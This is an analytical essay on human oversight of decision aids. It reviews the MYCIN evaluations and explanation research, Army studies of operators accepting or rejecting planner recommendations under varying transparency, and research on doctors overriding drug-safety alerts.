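In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues describe a study, first published in 1979, that tested the quality of MYCIN's recommendations. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, two less senior doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received and sent all the prescriptions, in random order, to eight specialists at other institutions, who did not know that one prescriber was a computer.

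The evaluators found MYCIN's prescription acceptable in 65% of their ratings. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, and the student got 30%. The best-rated specialist got 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the result is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. In all ten cases, MYCIN's drugs would have worked against the organism later found responsible, if it was treatable.

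The evaluators often disagreed. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. If a doctor had vetoed that recommendation, only half of the experts would have called her veto justified. In such a case, nobody can count justified vetoes, as in the X-ray example, without first deciding which experts to believe.

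Yu and colleagues left open whether practising physicians would accept the program and how it would affect patients. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so hospitals could not answer these questions or record how often doctors rejected its advice.

Good results for the program alone would not have shown how well doctors would do with its help. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) use probability theory to show that a person using an aid can easily do worse than the same person without it, even if the aid alone would do significantly better than the person. The outcome depends heavily on whether she can recognise when the aid, or her own judgment, is likely to be wrong. Someone who can't, like Dr Baker, whose vetoes were no better than random, loses by considering the advice and following it only some of the time.

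### The tetracycline rule

Clancey came to doubt that MYCIN's displays could teach anyone to recognise such situations. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he joined the project in January 1975 and was soon puzzled by a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He understood every word but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

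The problem became serious when Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) gives the rule as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline", and supplies the reasoning steps it leaves out. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which is an undesirable change to the body, so doctors should avoid it.

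MYCIN contained none of these steps. Its rule trace could show that the patient was seven and that the rule had therefore fired, but not why the rule was sound. The doctor needs a justification for that, which gives the medical grounds for the rule. Today's logs of which rules ran have the same limit.

The difference matters for vetoes. Clancey notes that experts can break a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification. Suppose a seven-year-old has a dangerous infection and the other drugs have failed. A doctor who knows that the rule against tetracycline protects the child's teeth can decide to accept the staining. If she sees only the rule, she can't tell whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or kill the child.

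Parts of the trace could also mislead. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids just because the alcoholism rule had the lower number. One rule applied only to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. Its age condition reflected an assumption that children are not alcoholics, but on the screen it looked like medical evidence.

The missing reasons were hard to add. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't say why the rules were correct, or answered slowly and tentatively. Some rules, such as the one that a male patient is not pregnant, need almost no justification. But causal explanations have no natural stopping point, and one involving tetracycline soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey concluded that the right level of detail depends on what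 readers already know and why they are asking.

Wallis and Shortliffe tried to adjust the level of explanation automatically. In their experimental program, users rated their expertise from 1 to 10. At level 3, the program explained that an overactive parathyroid gland raises the level of calcium in the blood, which causes kidney stones. At level 7, a user who asked about the breakdown of bone, one step in that process, got an answer about the cells and the chemical signal involved.

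A reason can also be memorable but false. Clancey's example is the old teaching that bacteria eat glucose, which helps students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. The sign is useful, but biologists have discredited the explanation. A student who used that explanation to decide when the rule might fail would be reasoning from a mistake.

### XPLAIN and the missing reasons

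In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) tried to give such programs the justifications they lacked. He compared existing systems to a person who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His test case was a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one.

In 1979 Swartout had medical students and more senior trainees use an earlier version of the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which it could explain from its own code. Others wanted justifications. When one asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

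The earlier program had a "why?" command. If a user typed it when the program requested the patient's blood calcium, the program listed its goals, which were to begin therapy, to check for sensitivities and to check for sensitivity due to calcium. As with MYCIN's WHY, the reply showed where the question fit in the program's plan, but it did not explain what calcium has to do with digitalis.

Swartout's new system, XPLAIN, includes a program that writes the medical adviser and records how it did so. The program draws on a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model holds facts about the body. For example, low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm. The domain principles are general methods, such as giving less of a drug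 if the patient has a condition that worsens its harmful effects.

The software breaks the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate poisoning. To do that, it searches the domain model for every condition that could combine with digitalis to cause a dangerous change. It finds low potassium and high calcium, and for each one it writes an instruction to reduce the dose.

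Because XPLAIN records this search, the finished adviser can show where an instruction came from. If a user asks why it needs the potassium level, it displays an explanation that low potassium and digitalis both increase the risk of ventricular fibrillation, so it lowers the dose when potassium is low. If the user then asks about calcium, it gives a shorter explanation that notes the similarity to potassium.

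A programmer could instead type a reason beside each rule. But somebody might later change the rule and forget to change the reason, and the program would then display a justification for something it no longer did. XPLAIN avoids this by deriving the instruction and its justification together. But if the domain model contained a false causal link, XPLAIN would write a bad instruction and display a coherent argument for it. A doctor would need to know the pharmacology to notice the error, but she would at least have a medical claim to check. Swartout also wanted justifications to show users when a program was being pushed beyond the limits of its expertise.

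He did not address another source of error. One participant in his trial did not understand a question about whether the patient's kidney function was "stable", because it was abnormal but not changing. A user who guesses wrong on such a question gives the program a false fact, and neither a trace nor a justification shows her that she has misunderstood.

### Acceptance and agreement with wrong advice

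Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested which of three kinds of explanation affects people most. Twenty practising auditors evaluated a simulated expert system's conclusions and saw a trace, a justification, and an account of the system's overall strategy. The explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

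This fits Clancey's and Swartout's view that a trace leaves out something users need, but it does not show that justifications improve decisions. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to hold in other fields where decisions are consequential and hard to verify. In those fields, it would also be hardest to notice when a persuasive justification supported a wrong conclusion.

The rule format may itself be persuasive. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) describes an experiment with 84 people. Participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice appeared as if-then rules and supposedly came from an expert system.

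Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, studied how people respond when an expert system is wrong. Of 71 participants, 36 agreed with the incorrect advice every time. They reported less mental effort, remembered less and found the cases easier than the others did. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system.

The two groups differed in what they chose to do, so the comparison can't establish that low effort caused the agreement. Some participants may have agreed for other reasons and then seen no need to think further. Still, about half of the participants never rejected the wrong advice. If Dijkstra is right that they agreed because they put in little effort, a better justification would not have helped them, because they would not have read it closely.

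In a 1993 article, Clancey wrote that if he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students, show them cases it handled well, and then challenge them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and explain why it failed. To succeed, the students would have to study the rules closely enough to find where those rules stop working.

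## Uncrewed-vehicle operators who see the planner's reasoning

The MYCIN studies left open whether displayed reasons help people reject bad advice. Military researchers tested this in the 2010s, when they wanted one person to supervise several drones and ground robots at once. One operator can't work out every route, so planning software proposes routes for the operator to accept or reject. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and their colleagues varied how much of the software's reasoning appeared on the screen and counted how often operators accepted right and wrong proposals.

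### What, why and what next

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out the model behind these experiments. An "agent" here is planning software or a robot that acts partly on its own. The model borrows from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues sort the information on the screen in a matching way:

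| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | A proposed route, drawn as a dashed line on a map |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | Larger icons for vehicles that can arrive sooner, with opacity showing how well each one suits the task |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, with the chance of success and the uncertainty | Expected fuel use, with a range |

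With the second level, an operator could see at a glance why the planner passed over the nearest vehicle, for example because it lacked the right equipment. In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one before, but a screen can show any combination of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposal and its expected outcome.

Their aim is appropriate reliance, and they state that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency".

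Their advice on showing uncertainty is partly at odds with this aim. They recommend ranges and graphics over numerical probabilities, which people often misread. They also advise describing military outcomes as chances of success, because people take bigger risks when the same odds are presented as a loss. But an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure are the same forecast, so if operators accept more plans under one wording than the other, the difference is due to the wording rather than the planner's reliability.

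### Plan A or Plan B

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with college students who directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles defending a military base. Bhaskara (2017) describes the task in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review of five such studies. For each mission, the planner offered two plans and recommended Plan A. The student compared the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each plan, considered what the commander wanted, and either accepted Plan A or switched to Plan B. Before each mission, the student received four messages containing patrol reports, vehicle updates or information from the commander. Two of the four were relevant to the choice.

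The researchers compared three displays. The first showed only the plan, such as a search of one sector by a friendly boat. The second added the planner's reasons, in a text box and in a chart whose wedges varied in size and colour with factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty, by making some wedges and vehicle icons transparent and adding statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

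| Display | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Operators beat the planner if its accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 70% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 84% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 88% |

When the students saw the planner's reasons, they accepted more of its correct recommendations and rejected more of its wrong ones, so they had become better at telling them apart. If the reasons had merely made the planner more persuasive, the students would have rejected fewer of the wrong ones. Adding statements of uncertainty raised rejections of wrong recommendations by another 14 points. Acceptance of correct ones rose by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant, but it would have fallen if the students had simply become warier of everything the planner recommended.

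The last column is calculated from the other two. If the planner is right in a share a of cases, students with the fullest display choose correctly in a share 0.89a + 0.81(1 − a), which is greater than a only if a is below about 88%. If the planner were right 95% of the time, the same students would be right only about 89% of the time, and the mission would go better if they accepted every plan. This assumes that their rates would stay the same with a better planner. After seeing it succeed, they might reject fewer correct plans but also miss more of its errors.

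In Mercado's experiment, neither response times nor the students' workload ratings differed between displays, although Chen and colleagues had expected extra information to mean extra work. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a modified screen that separated uncertainty from the planner's other predictions. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army programme, reports that performance was again best with the fullest display and that workload did not rise, but that people took longer to decide. It also cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people classified targets more accurately when they could see the software's uncertainty, but decided more slowly and had a higher workload.

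The replication's support is weaker than it first seems. Bhaskara notes that an early account of it reported no significance tests, and that participants found the display that included uncertainty information the least usable.

### A convoy and a report of fog

In a second series of experiments, more information made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people aged 18 to 32 guided a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. They also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from command, with a new message arriving about every 30 seconds.

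Icons on the map marked possible hazards on the convoy's route. Whenever the convoy approached one, a planner called RoboLeader proposed a detour. Messages from command told the operator whether the hazard was real or had cleared, and the operator was supposed to reject the detour if the hazard had cleared. Each operator made 18 of these decisions over three missions, and RoboLeader was right in 12 and wrong in 6.

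Twenty people saw only "Change to convoy path recommended". Another 20 also saw the hazard, such as dense fog. The remaining 20 saw both, plus the age of the hazard report, such as one hour.

| RoboLeader's message | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals rejected | Veto rate | Trust rating (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 93% | 46% | 20% | 58.6 |
| Recommendation and hazard | 91% | 81% | 33% | 54.4 |
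| Recommendation, hazard and age of report | 94% | 56% | 23% | 61.6 |

Naming the hazard cut the average number of wrong proposals people accepted from 3.25 to 1.14 out of 6. Adding the age of the report raised it to 2.65. Both changes were statistically significant, but the small differences in how often people accepted correct proposals were not.

In this experiment the veto rate was a fair guide to performance, because nearly all the extra vetoes fell on wrong proposals. The share of vetoes that were justified was a poorer guide. It was 82% both for the people who saw only the hazard and for those who also saw the age of the report, but the first group caught 81% of the errors while the second, which vetoed too seldom, caught only 56%.

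The 20 people who were given no reasons differed greatly. Six accepted every wrong proposal and two accepted none. As a group, they leaned heavily towards accepting, but they could tell right proposals from wrong ones to some extent. They rejected only 7% of the correct proposals, whereas people deciding by coin toss would have rejected half of both kinds. Wright and colleagues are therefore too harsh in describing the group as doing no better than chance, on the grounds that half its members accepted most of the wrong proposals and half did not.

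Wright and colleagues had predicted that one reason would help and that more detail would hurt. They suggest the extra detail may have hurt because it overloaded people or because it was ambiguous. Overload seems unlikely, because the addition was only a few words and, according to Bhaskara, overall workload ratings did not differ between the groups. Ambiguity fits better, because an operator who reads that a report of fog is four hours old has to guess whether fog lasts that long. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, the screen showed the planner's uncertainties explicitly.

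The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told participants that the proposed detour was at least as safe as the original route. Anyone who was unsure whether the fog had cleared could therefore take the detour without adding to the convoy's risk. Wright and colleagues count every such acceptance as complacency, but some may have been reasonable caution. An experiment in which a needless detour exposed the convoy to some new danger would distinguish complacency from caution.

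Decision times are inconclusive evidence of complacency. Wright and colleagues treat a quick decision as a possible sign of it, but the group that saw only the hazard accepted wrong proposals fastest, in about 6 seconds compared with 8 in each of the other groups, and also made the fewest such mistakes. Only 11 of its members made any, so the 6-second average is based on few decisions.

### Trust ratings and what they miss

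Wright and colleagues expected trust to be highest among the people who saw the hazard alone, but trust and rated usability were both lowest in that group. The difference in trust was statistically significant only when compared with the group that also saw the age of the report. Still, choosing a display by questionnaire would have meant picking one that let through more than twice as many errors as the best one.

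Lower trust was arguably more appropriate for a planner that was wrong a third of the time. In Mercado's experiment, participants trusted the planner's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the simplest, and their reliance improved too. Trust can therefore rise or fall while people get better at catching errors.

This limits what can be learned from a study of airline pilots that researchers often cite in favour of displaying reasons. *Engineering trust in complex automated systems* (Lyons and others, 2016) described the approach. A follow-up, *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), asked 13 commercial pilots to land several aircraft at once using software that recommends emergency landing sites. The pilots used the existing screen, a version that added a number for how likely a landing was to succeed, and a version that gave the logic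 behind the recommendation.

The study measured how much pilots trusted the software, not how well they could tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. A pilot might trust the software more after reading its logic because the logic is sound, or because it is well written. To find out which, the researchers would have to plant errors, such as a site with a runway too short for the aircraft, and compare how often pilots caught them with and without the logic on the screen.

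A third Army project measured understanding, which is closer to discrimination than trust is. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Selkowitz and colleagues gave people a display for a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers, and paused the simulation to ask what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. People understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display included the robot's own predictions than when it stopped at reasons. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain. The participants had no recommendations to accept or reject, so the study could not test whether they would have used what they understood.

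### Facts the planner lacked

The operators in the two successful experiments had information that the planner did not use. For example, RoboLeader might propose a detour because of dense fog after command has reported that the fog has lifted. An operator who sees only the proposal has to remember which of the many recent messages is relevant, but one who also sees the reason, "dense fog", knows what to look for and can reject the detour without any expertise in planning routes.

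The same holds for more complex plans. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* gives the example of a planner that lists the constraints it considered. An operator who has read an intelligence report may know that one of them no longer matters. Without the list, she might never realise that satisfying that constraint had made the plan worse. In other experiments, explanations did not improve discrimination, perhaps because participants had no facts of their own to check the reasons against.

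A second experiment by Wright and colleagues suggests that reasons don't help more when operators know more. In this experiment, the map marked possible hazards on the proposed detour as well as on the original route. Naming the reason had little effect on how often people accepted wrong proposals, and adding the age of the report again seemed to encourage complacency. People could compare both routes themselves, so they probably needed RoboLeader's reasons less. If so, a reason is most useful to someone who has the decisive fact but can't easily see that it is decisive.

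The effect of showing reasons in that experiment also varied with how prone people were to complacency, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire about attitudes to automation. High and low scorers accepted wrong proposals about equally often when they saw no reasons, but low scorers did better than high scorers when reasons were shown. The 2018 review concludes that the reasons hurt people who were already inclined to leave decisions to the machine more than they helped anyone.

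The laboratory conditions in Mercado's experiment were also favourable because the planner was simulated and the information supporting its recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. An operator could therefore rely on the reasons while doubting the conclusion. A real planner's stated reasons might not reflect its actual reasoning, and checking them could then reassure an operator about a bad plan.

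In the convoy experiments, command sent a message that exposed each of RoboLeader's errors. An operator would get no comparable warning if a planner used the wrong slope for a hill. RoboLeader was also wrong in one of every three proposals, which gave people frequent reminders to check. Neither series shows how carefully someone would read a planner's reasons if it failed only once a month.

Chen and colleagues point out in their 2018 review that an operator who rightly overrides a bad plan may replace it with another bad one. They propose letting the operator correct the planner's reasoning instead. For example, she could tell the planner to ignore a constraint that no longer applies, and it would work out a new plan.

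## Prescribing alerts that doctors override

Hospitals use rule display every day, on a larger scale than any laboratory experiment could. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software checks the order against rules about allergies, interactions and doses. If the order triggers a rule, the software shows a message naming the problem, and the doctor either cancels the order or overrides the alert. The software logs each response, so researchers have millions of overrides to count. The log alone can't show whether doctors were right to override, so some researchers have also reviewed patients' records to judge that.

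### How an order sets off an alert

The rules usually come from a drug database outside the hospital. Interaction rules cover risky pairs of drugs, and dose rules set limits that may depend on age, weight or kidney function. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the allergy check at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. The software compares each new order with the allergies in the patient's record and raises an alert if the record lists an allergy to that drug or a related one. An order for codeine, for example, sets off an alert if the record lists a morphine allergy. The order then stops until the doctor accepts the alert or overrides it and picks a reason from a list.

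The message works like a one-step MYCIN trace and has the same strength, because a doctor who sees which fact triggered the rule may know that the fact is wrong. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018), a study of six intensive care units, describes a record that listed a severe reaction to seafood as an allergy to iodine. The software therefore warned against amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. In intensive care units in Boston, doctors often stopped one blood thinner as they ordered another, and the software warned about the combination because it still counted the first drug as active.

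### Override rates since 2006

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, based on the nine of its 17 papers that gave figures. The main exception was serious overdose alerts. Doctors at one hospital overrode only 27% of these.

Later studies found similar results. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. The trade publication McKnight's reported that nearly 3,000 doctors in three US states overrode more than 90% of some 235,000 interaction alerts in 2006. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts.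 The software there produced more than three alerts per inpatient drug order. In Alabama, doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant warnings, and found that doctors accepted 40% of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it calls override rates above 90% for interaction alerts a robust finding across health systems.

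The logs can also understate the override rate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of emergency prescribing, found that many doctors who cancelled an order after an alert later re-entered it. The researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, although the log recorded the alert as accepted.

Some experts have proposed that doctors should override no more than 40% of alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues noted that the experts gave no explanation for this limit, and a single figure is hard to justify without knowing how many alerts should be overridden.

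### Checking whether doctors were right

In a 2014 study of outpatient clinics, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts on about two million drug orders. Doctors overrode 82,889 of them, or 53%, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports that reviewers judged a sample of the overrides and, by coincidence, also found 53% of them appropriate. Overrides of a yes-or-no recommendation must be right more than half the time to do more good than harm, and this sample was barely above that threshold.

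Other researchers have made similar checks in hospital wards, intensive care and primary care. Multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that reviewers considered wrong gives a rough idea of how often doctors dismissed an alert they should have heeded:

| Setting | Alerts overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate | Implied wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinics | 53% | 53% | 25 |
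| A 793-bed teaching hospital | 73% | 60% | 29 |
| Six intensive care units in Boston | 89% | 82% | 16 |
| Primary care, interaction alerts only | 60% | 68% | 19 |

The intensive care doctors overrode the most alerts and, on this estimate, made the fewest wrong overrides. The estimate in the last column depends on the reviewed overrides being typical, which is doubtful because the intensive care reviewers looked only at kinds of alert they had already chosen as important, and the primary care sample came from the 62 doctors who overrode most often. The table also leaves out the opposite mistake, in which a doctor obeys a bad alert and changes a good prescription, because these studies reviewed only overrides.

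Whether reviewers judged an override appropriate depended more on the type of alert than on the setting. They approved 92% of outpatient overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of overrides of kidney-function alerts. At the 793-bed hospital, the figures were 96.5% and 2.2%. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) likewise found that only 29% of 289 overrides of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys were appropriate.

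In the Boston intensive care units, the pattern for kidney alerts was reversed. Doctors overrode 97% of them and were mostly right. About half of the overrides that reviewers examined were for potassium and magnesium supplements, where the alerts had little clinical importance. Doctors in the same units overrode only 2% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but reviewers considered 18 of the 21 overrides they examined wrong. A manager who looked for bad decisions only among the most frequently overridden alerts would have missed these.

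The Boston reviewers also checked for harm and found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness. Other reviewers, who did not know which overrides had been appropriate, decided whether a drug had caused harm. But 52 of the 56 events were only possible drug harm, and 36 were an abnormal interval on a heart tracing, which indicates a risk of a dangerous rhythm but may not count as an injury in other studies.

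Most overrides cause no detectable harm. In three studies from the 2006 review, adverse events followed 2% to 6% of overridden alerts, and the two studies that assessed preventability found that preventable events followed fewer than 1% of overrides. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier intensive care study that found seven adverse drug events among more than 47,000 overridden alerts. These events were more likely after a mistaken override.

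All these results depend on what reviewers count as appropriate. The two Boston pharmacists agreed on 92% of cases, far more than the specialists who rated MYCIN's prescriptions, but they were applying criteria written in advance. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* counted an override of an interaction alert as wrong if the drug combination put the patient at risk, however rare the harm, and so counted all 15 such overrides as wrong. An override would have counted as wrong even if the doctor had weighed a small risk against the need for the drug and planned to watch the patient closely.

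### Alert fatigue

Van der Sijs was leading the introduction of electronic prescribing at a Rotterdam hospital in 2003 when doctors told her that most alerts were useless and that they often overrode them without reading them. This alarmed her, she recalls in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009). The problem is usually called alert fatigue. Too many alerts use up doctors' time and mental energy until they ignore important ones along with the rest. In her 2006 review, she noted that nobody had studied alert fatigue thoroughly.

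High override rates don't show that doctors have alert fatigue, because a doctor without it would also override a bad alert. If fatigue is the cause, we would expect doctors to respond to a smaller share of alerts as they see more of them, and to miss important ones too.

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors override a larger share of alerts when they see more of them. At one hospital, overrides of allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. Cho and colleagues found that prescribers who saw more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70%. But doctors who see many such alerts may also treat more kidney patients and know the drugs better. The 2006 review found no relation between the volume of alerts and the override rate across studies. For instance, doctors overrode 94% of alerts in a system that issued them on 14% of orders, and 55% in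 one that issued them on 30%. With so few studies, the review could easily have missed a real relation.

The Alabama allergy alerts are better evidence of habit, because the override rate hardly changed with the case:

| Allergy alerts in Alabama, 2023 | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Life-threatening reaction on record | 98.5% |
| Milder reaction on record | 98.9% |
| Recorded allergy to the same drug | 98.7% |
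| Recorded allergy to another drug in its class | 99.0% |
| Patient had received the drug before | 98.9% |
| No record of the patient receiving it | 98.8% |

If doctors had weighed each alert, they would surely have responded differently to a past anaphylactic reaction than to past nausea. Masud and colleagues suggest that overriding may have become automatic. But doctors at the hospital overrode 81% of interruptive alerts of all kinds, so they had not stopped responding altogether. They may have learned, correctly, that allergy alerts are nearly always false alarms, and then stopped reading them. The habit would then have come from good judgment, but it would be dangerous in the rare case where an alert was right.

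Doctors respond differently to some other alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed warnings about a group of common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, and the acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. These doctors were clearly responding to the patient's history, whether or not past use is a good enough reason to ignore the genetic risk.

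General exhaustion is also a poor explanation for what happened in the Boston units, where doctors overrode nearly all kidney alerts but almost none of those about older patients. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) therefore warns managers not to equate overrides with fatigue or unsafe care.

### What the logged reasons are worth

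Many systems ask doctors why they are overriding an alert. The answers should help distinguish justified overrides from careless ones, but a doctor in a hurry may pick any reason that clears the screen. In Alabama, the most common reason for overriding an allergy alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (43%), even though the alerts weren't about interactions. The next most common was "Chart Review: No action" (29%). Doctors there told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipate false alarms and choose a meaningless reason, such as the default.

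Many doctors give no reason for an override when giving one is optional. In the Saudi study, doctors gave no reason for 38% of overrides, and the Boston intensive care doctors gave one for 28% of the overrides of interaction alerts that reviewers examined. At six US Veterans Affairs medical centres, the reasons doctors typed seldom contained anything a pharmacist could use to judge the risk to the patient.

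A reason is worth more when doctors choose it deliberately. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* looked at "Inaccurate warning", which doctors used for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Just 22 of 493 prescribers ever chose it, and the most frequent users also gave many other reasons, so it was probably not a reflex. Reviewers checked 93 of these overrides:

| Alert type | Overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" | Judged appropriate |
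|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 48 | 40 |
| Dose | 30 | 21 |
| Interaction | 15 | 0 |

The allergy complaints were useful for finding errors in the records. In 30 cases the patient had already tolerated the drug. Yet staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries during the patient's stay in intensive care, so the others could set off the same alert again. The hospital's earlier software had offered to delete a wrong allergy as soon as the doctor reported it.

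"Will monitor," another common answer, accounted for a third of the reasons in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Unlike most reasons, it is a promise that a hospital can check. The Boston researchers suggested having the software act on it, for example by ordering a digoxin blood test when a doctor gives this reason for overriding a warning about amiodarone and digoxin.

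### Removing alerts and ranking them

In May 2015 the Boston hospital replaced its own software, which staff had tuned to leave out unhelpful warnings, with a commercial system. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and override rates for some types went up. The new system also showed alerts later, when the doctor signed the order, so the extra volume may not be the only cause of the higher override rates.

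Deciding which alerts to remove is hard. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists in Rotterdam about 24 interaction alerts that doctors frequently overrode, and concluded that there were "limited opportunities" for turning them off safely across the hospital. One alternative is to hide an alert only from specialists who know the risk, such as kidney specialists prescribing ciclosporin. But expertise doesn't prevent slips in carrying out an adequate plan. The 2006 review cites a British study in which such slips, made when doctors were busy or interrupted, accounted for 57% of prescribing errors.

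Masud and colleagues estimate that the Alabama hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had already received the drug. The lower figure is easier to defend because it includes only alerts for patients who received the drug after their allergy was recorded. In the other 18% of alerts, the patient had received the drug only before then, and in some of those cases the earlier dose may have caused the recorded reaction. Even the lower figure is valid only if the patients tolerated the drug, which a record of administration doesn't prove.

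Ranking alerts by severity has produced mixed results. At one hospital, doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts and 53% of minor ones, so the ranking seems to have guided them. In another study, doctors overrode 89% of high-level interaction alerts and 85% of low-level ones. When van der Sijs added each alert's seriousness to its text in Rotterdam, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That could be an improvement if the additional overrides were of trivial alerts.

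The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024) limited drug interaction alerts to combinations they considered high-risk. The units switched to these alerts one after another in random order. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). This result measures the drugs patients received, not how often doctors overrode alerts. Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, so the 12% reduction combines the benefit of removing poor alerts with that of introducing good ones.

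### Filtering with machine learning

Newer systems use large collections of prescriptions to learn which orders look wrong. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes one called MedAware at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's rule-based system. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and "caused over 8 times as many prescribing changes".

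The last figure is probably a rate per alert. If it were a total, fewer than one in 800 of the old alerts could have changed a prescription, even if doctors acted on every new one. As a rate, it would mean that a hundredth of the alerts, each eight times as likely to change an order, produced only about 8% as many changes overall. Doctors would have far fewer pointless interruptions, but patients may have needed some of the lost changes.

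MedAware also finds problems that fixed rules miss. In a study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have produced 68% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Reviewers considered about 80% of a sample of the alerts clinically valid.

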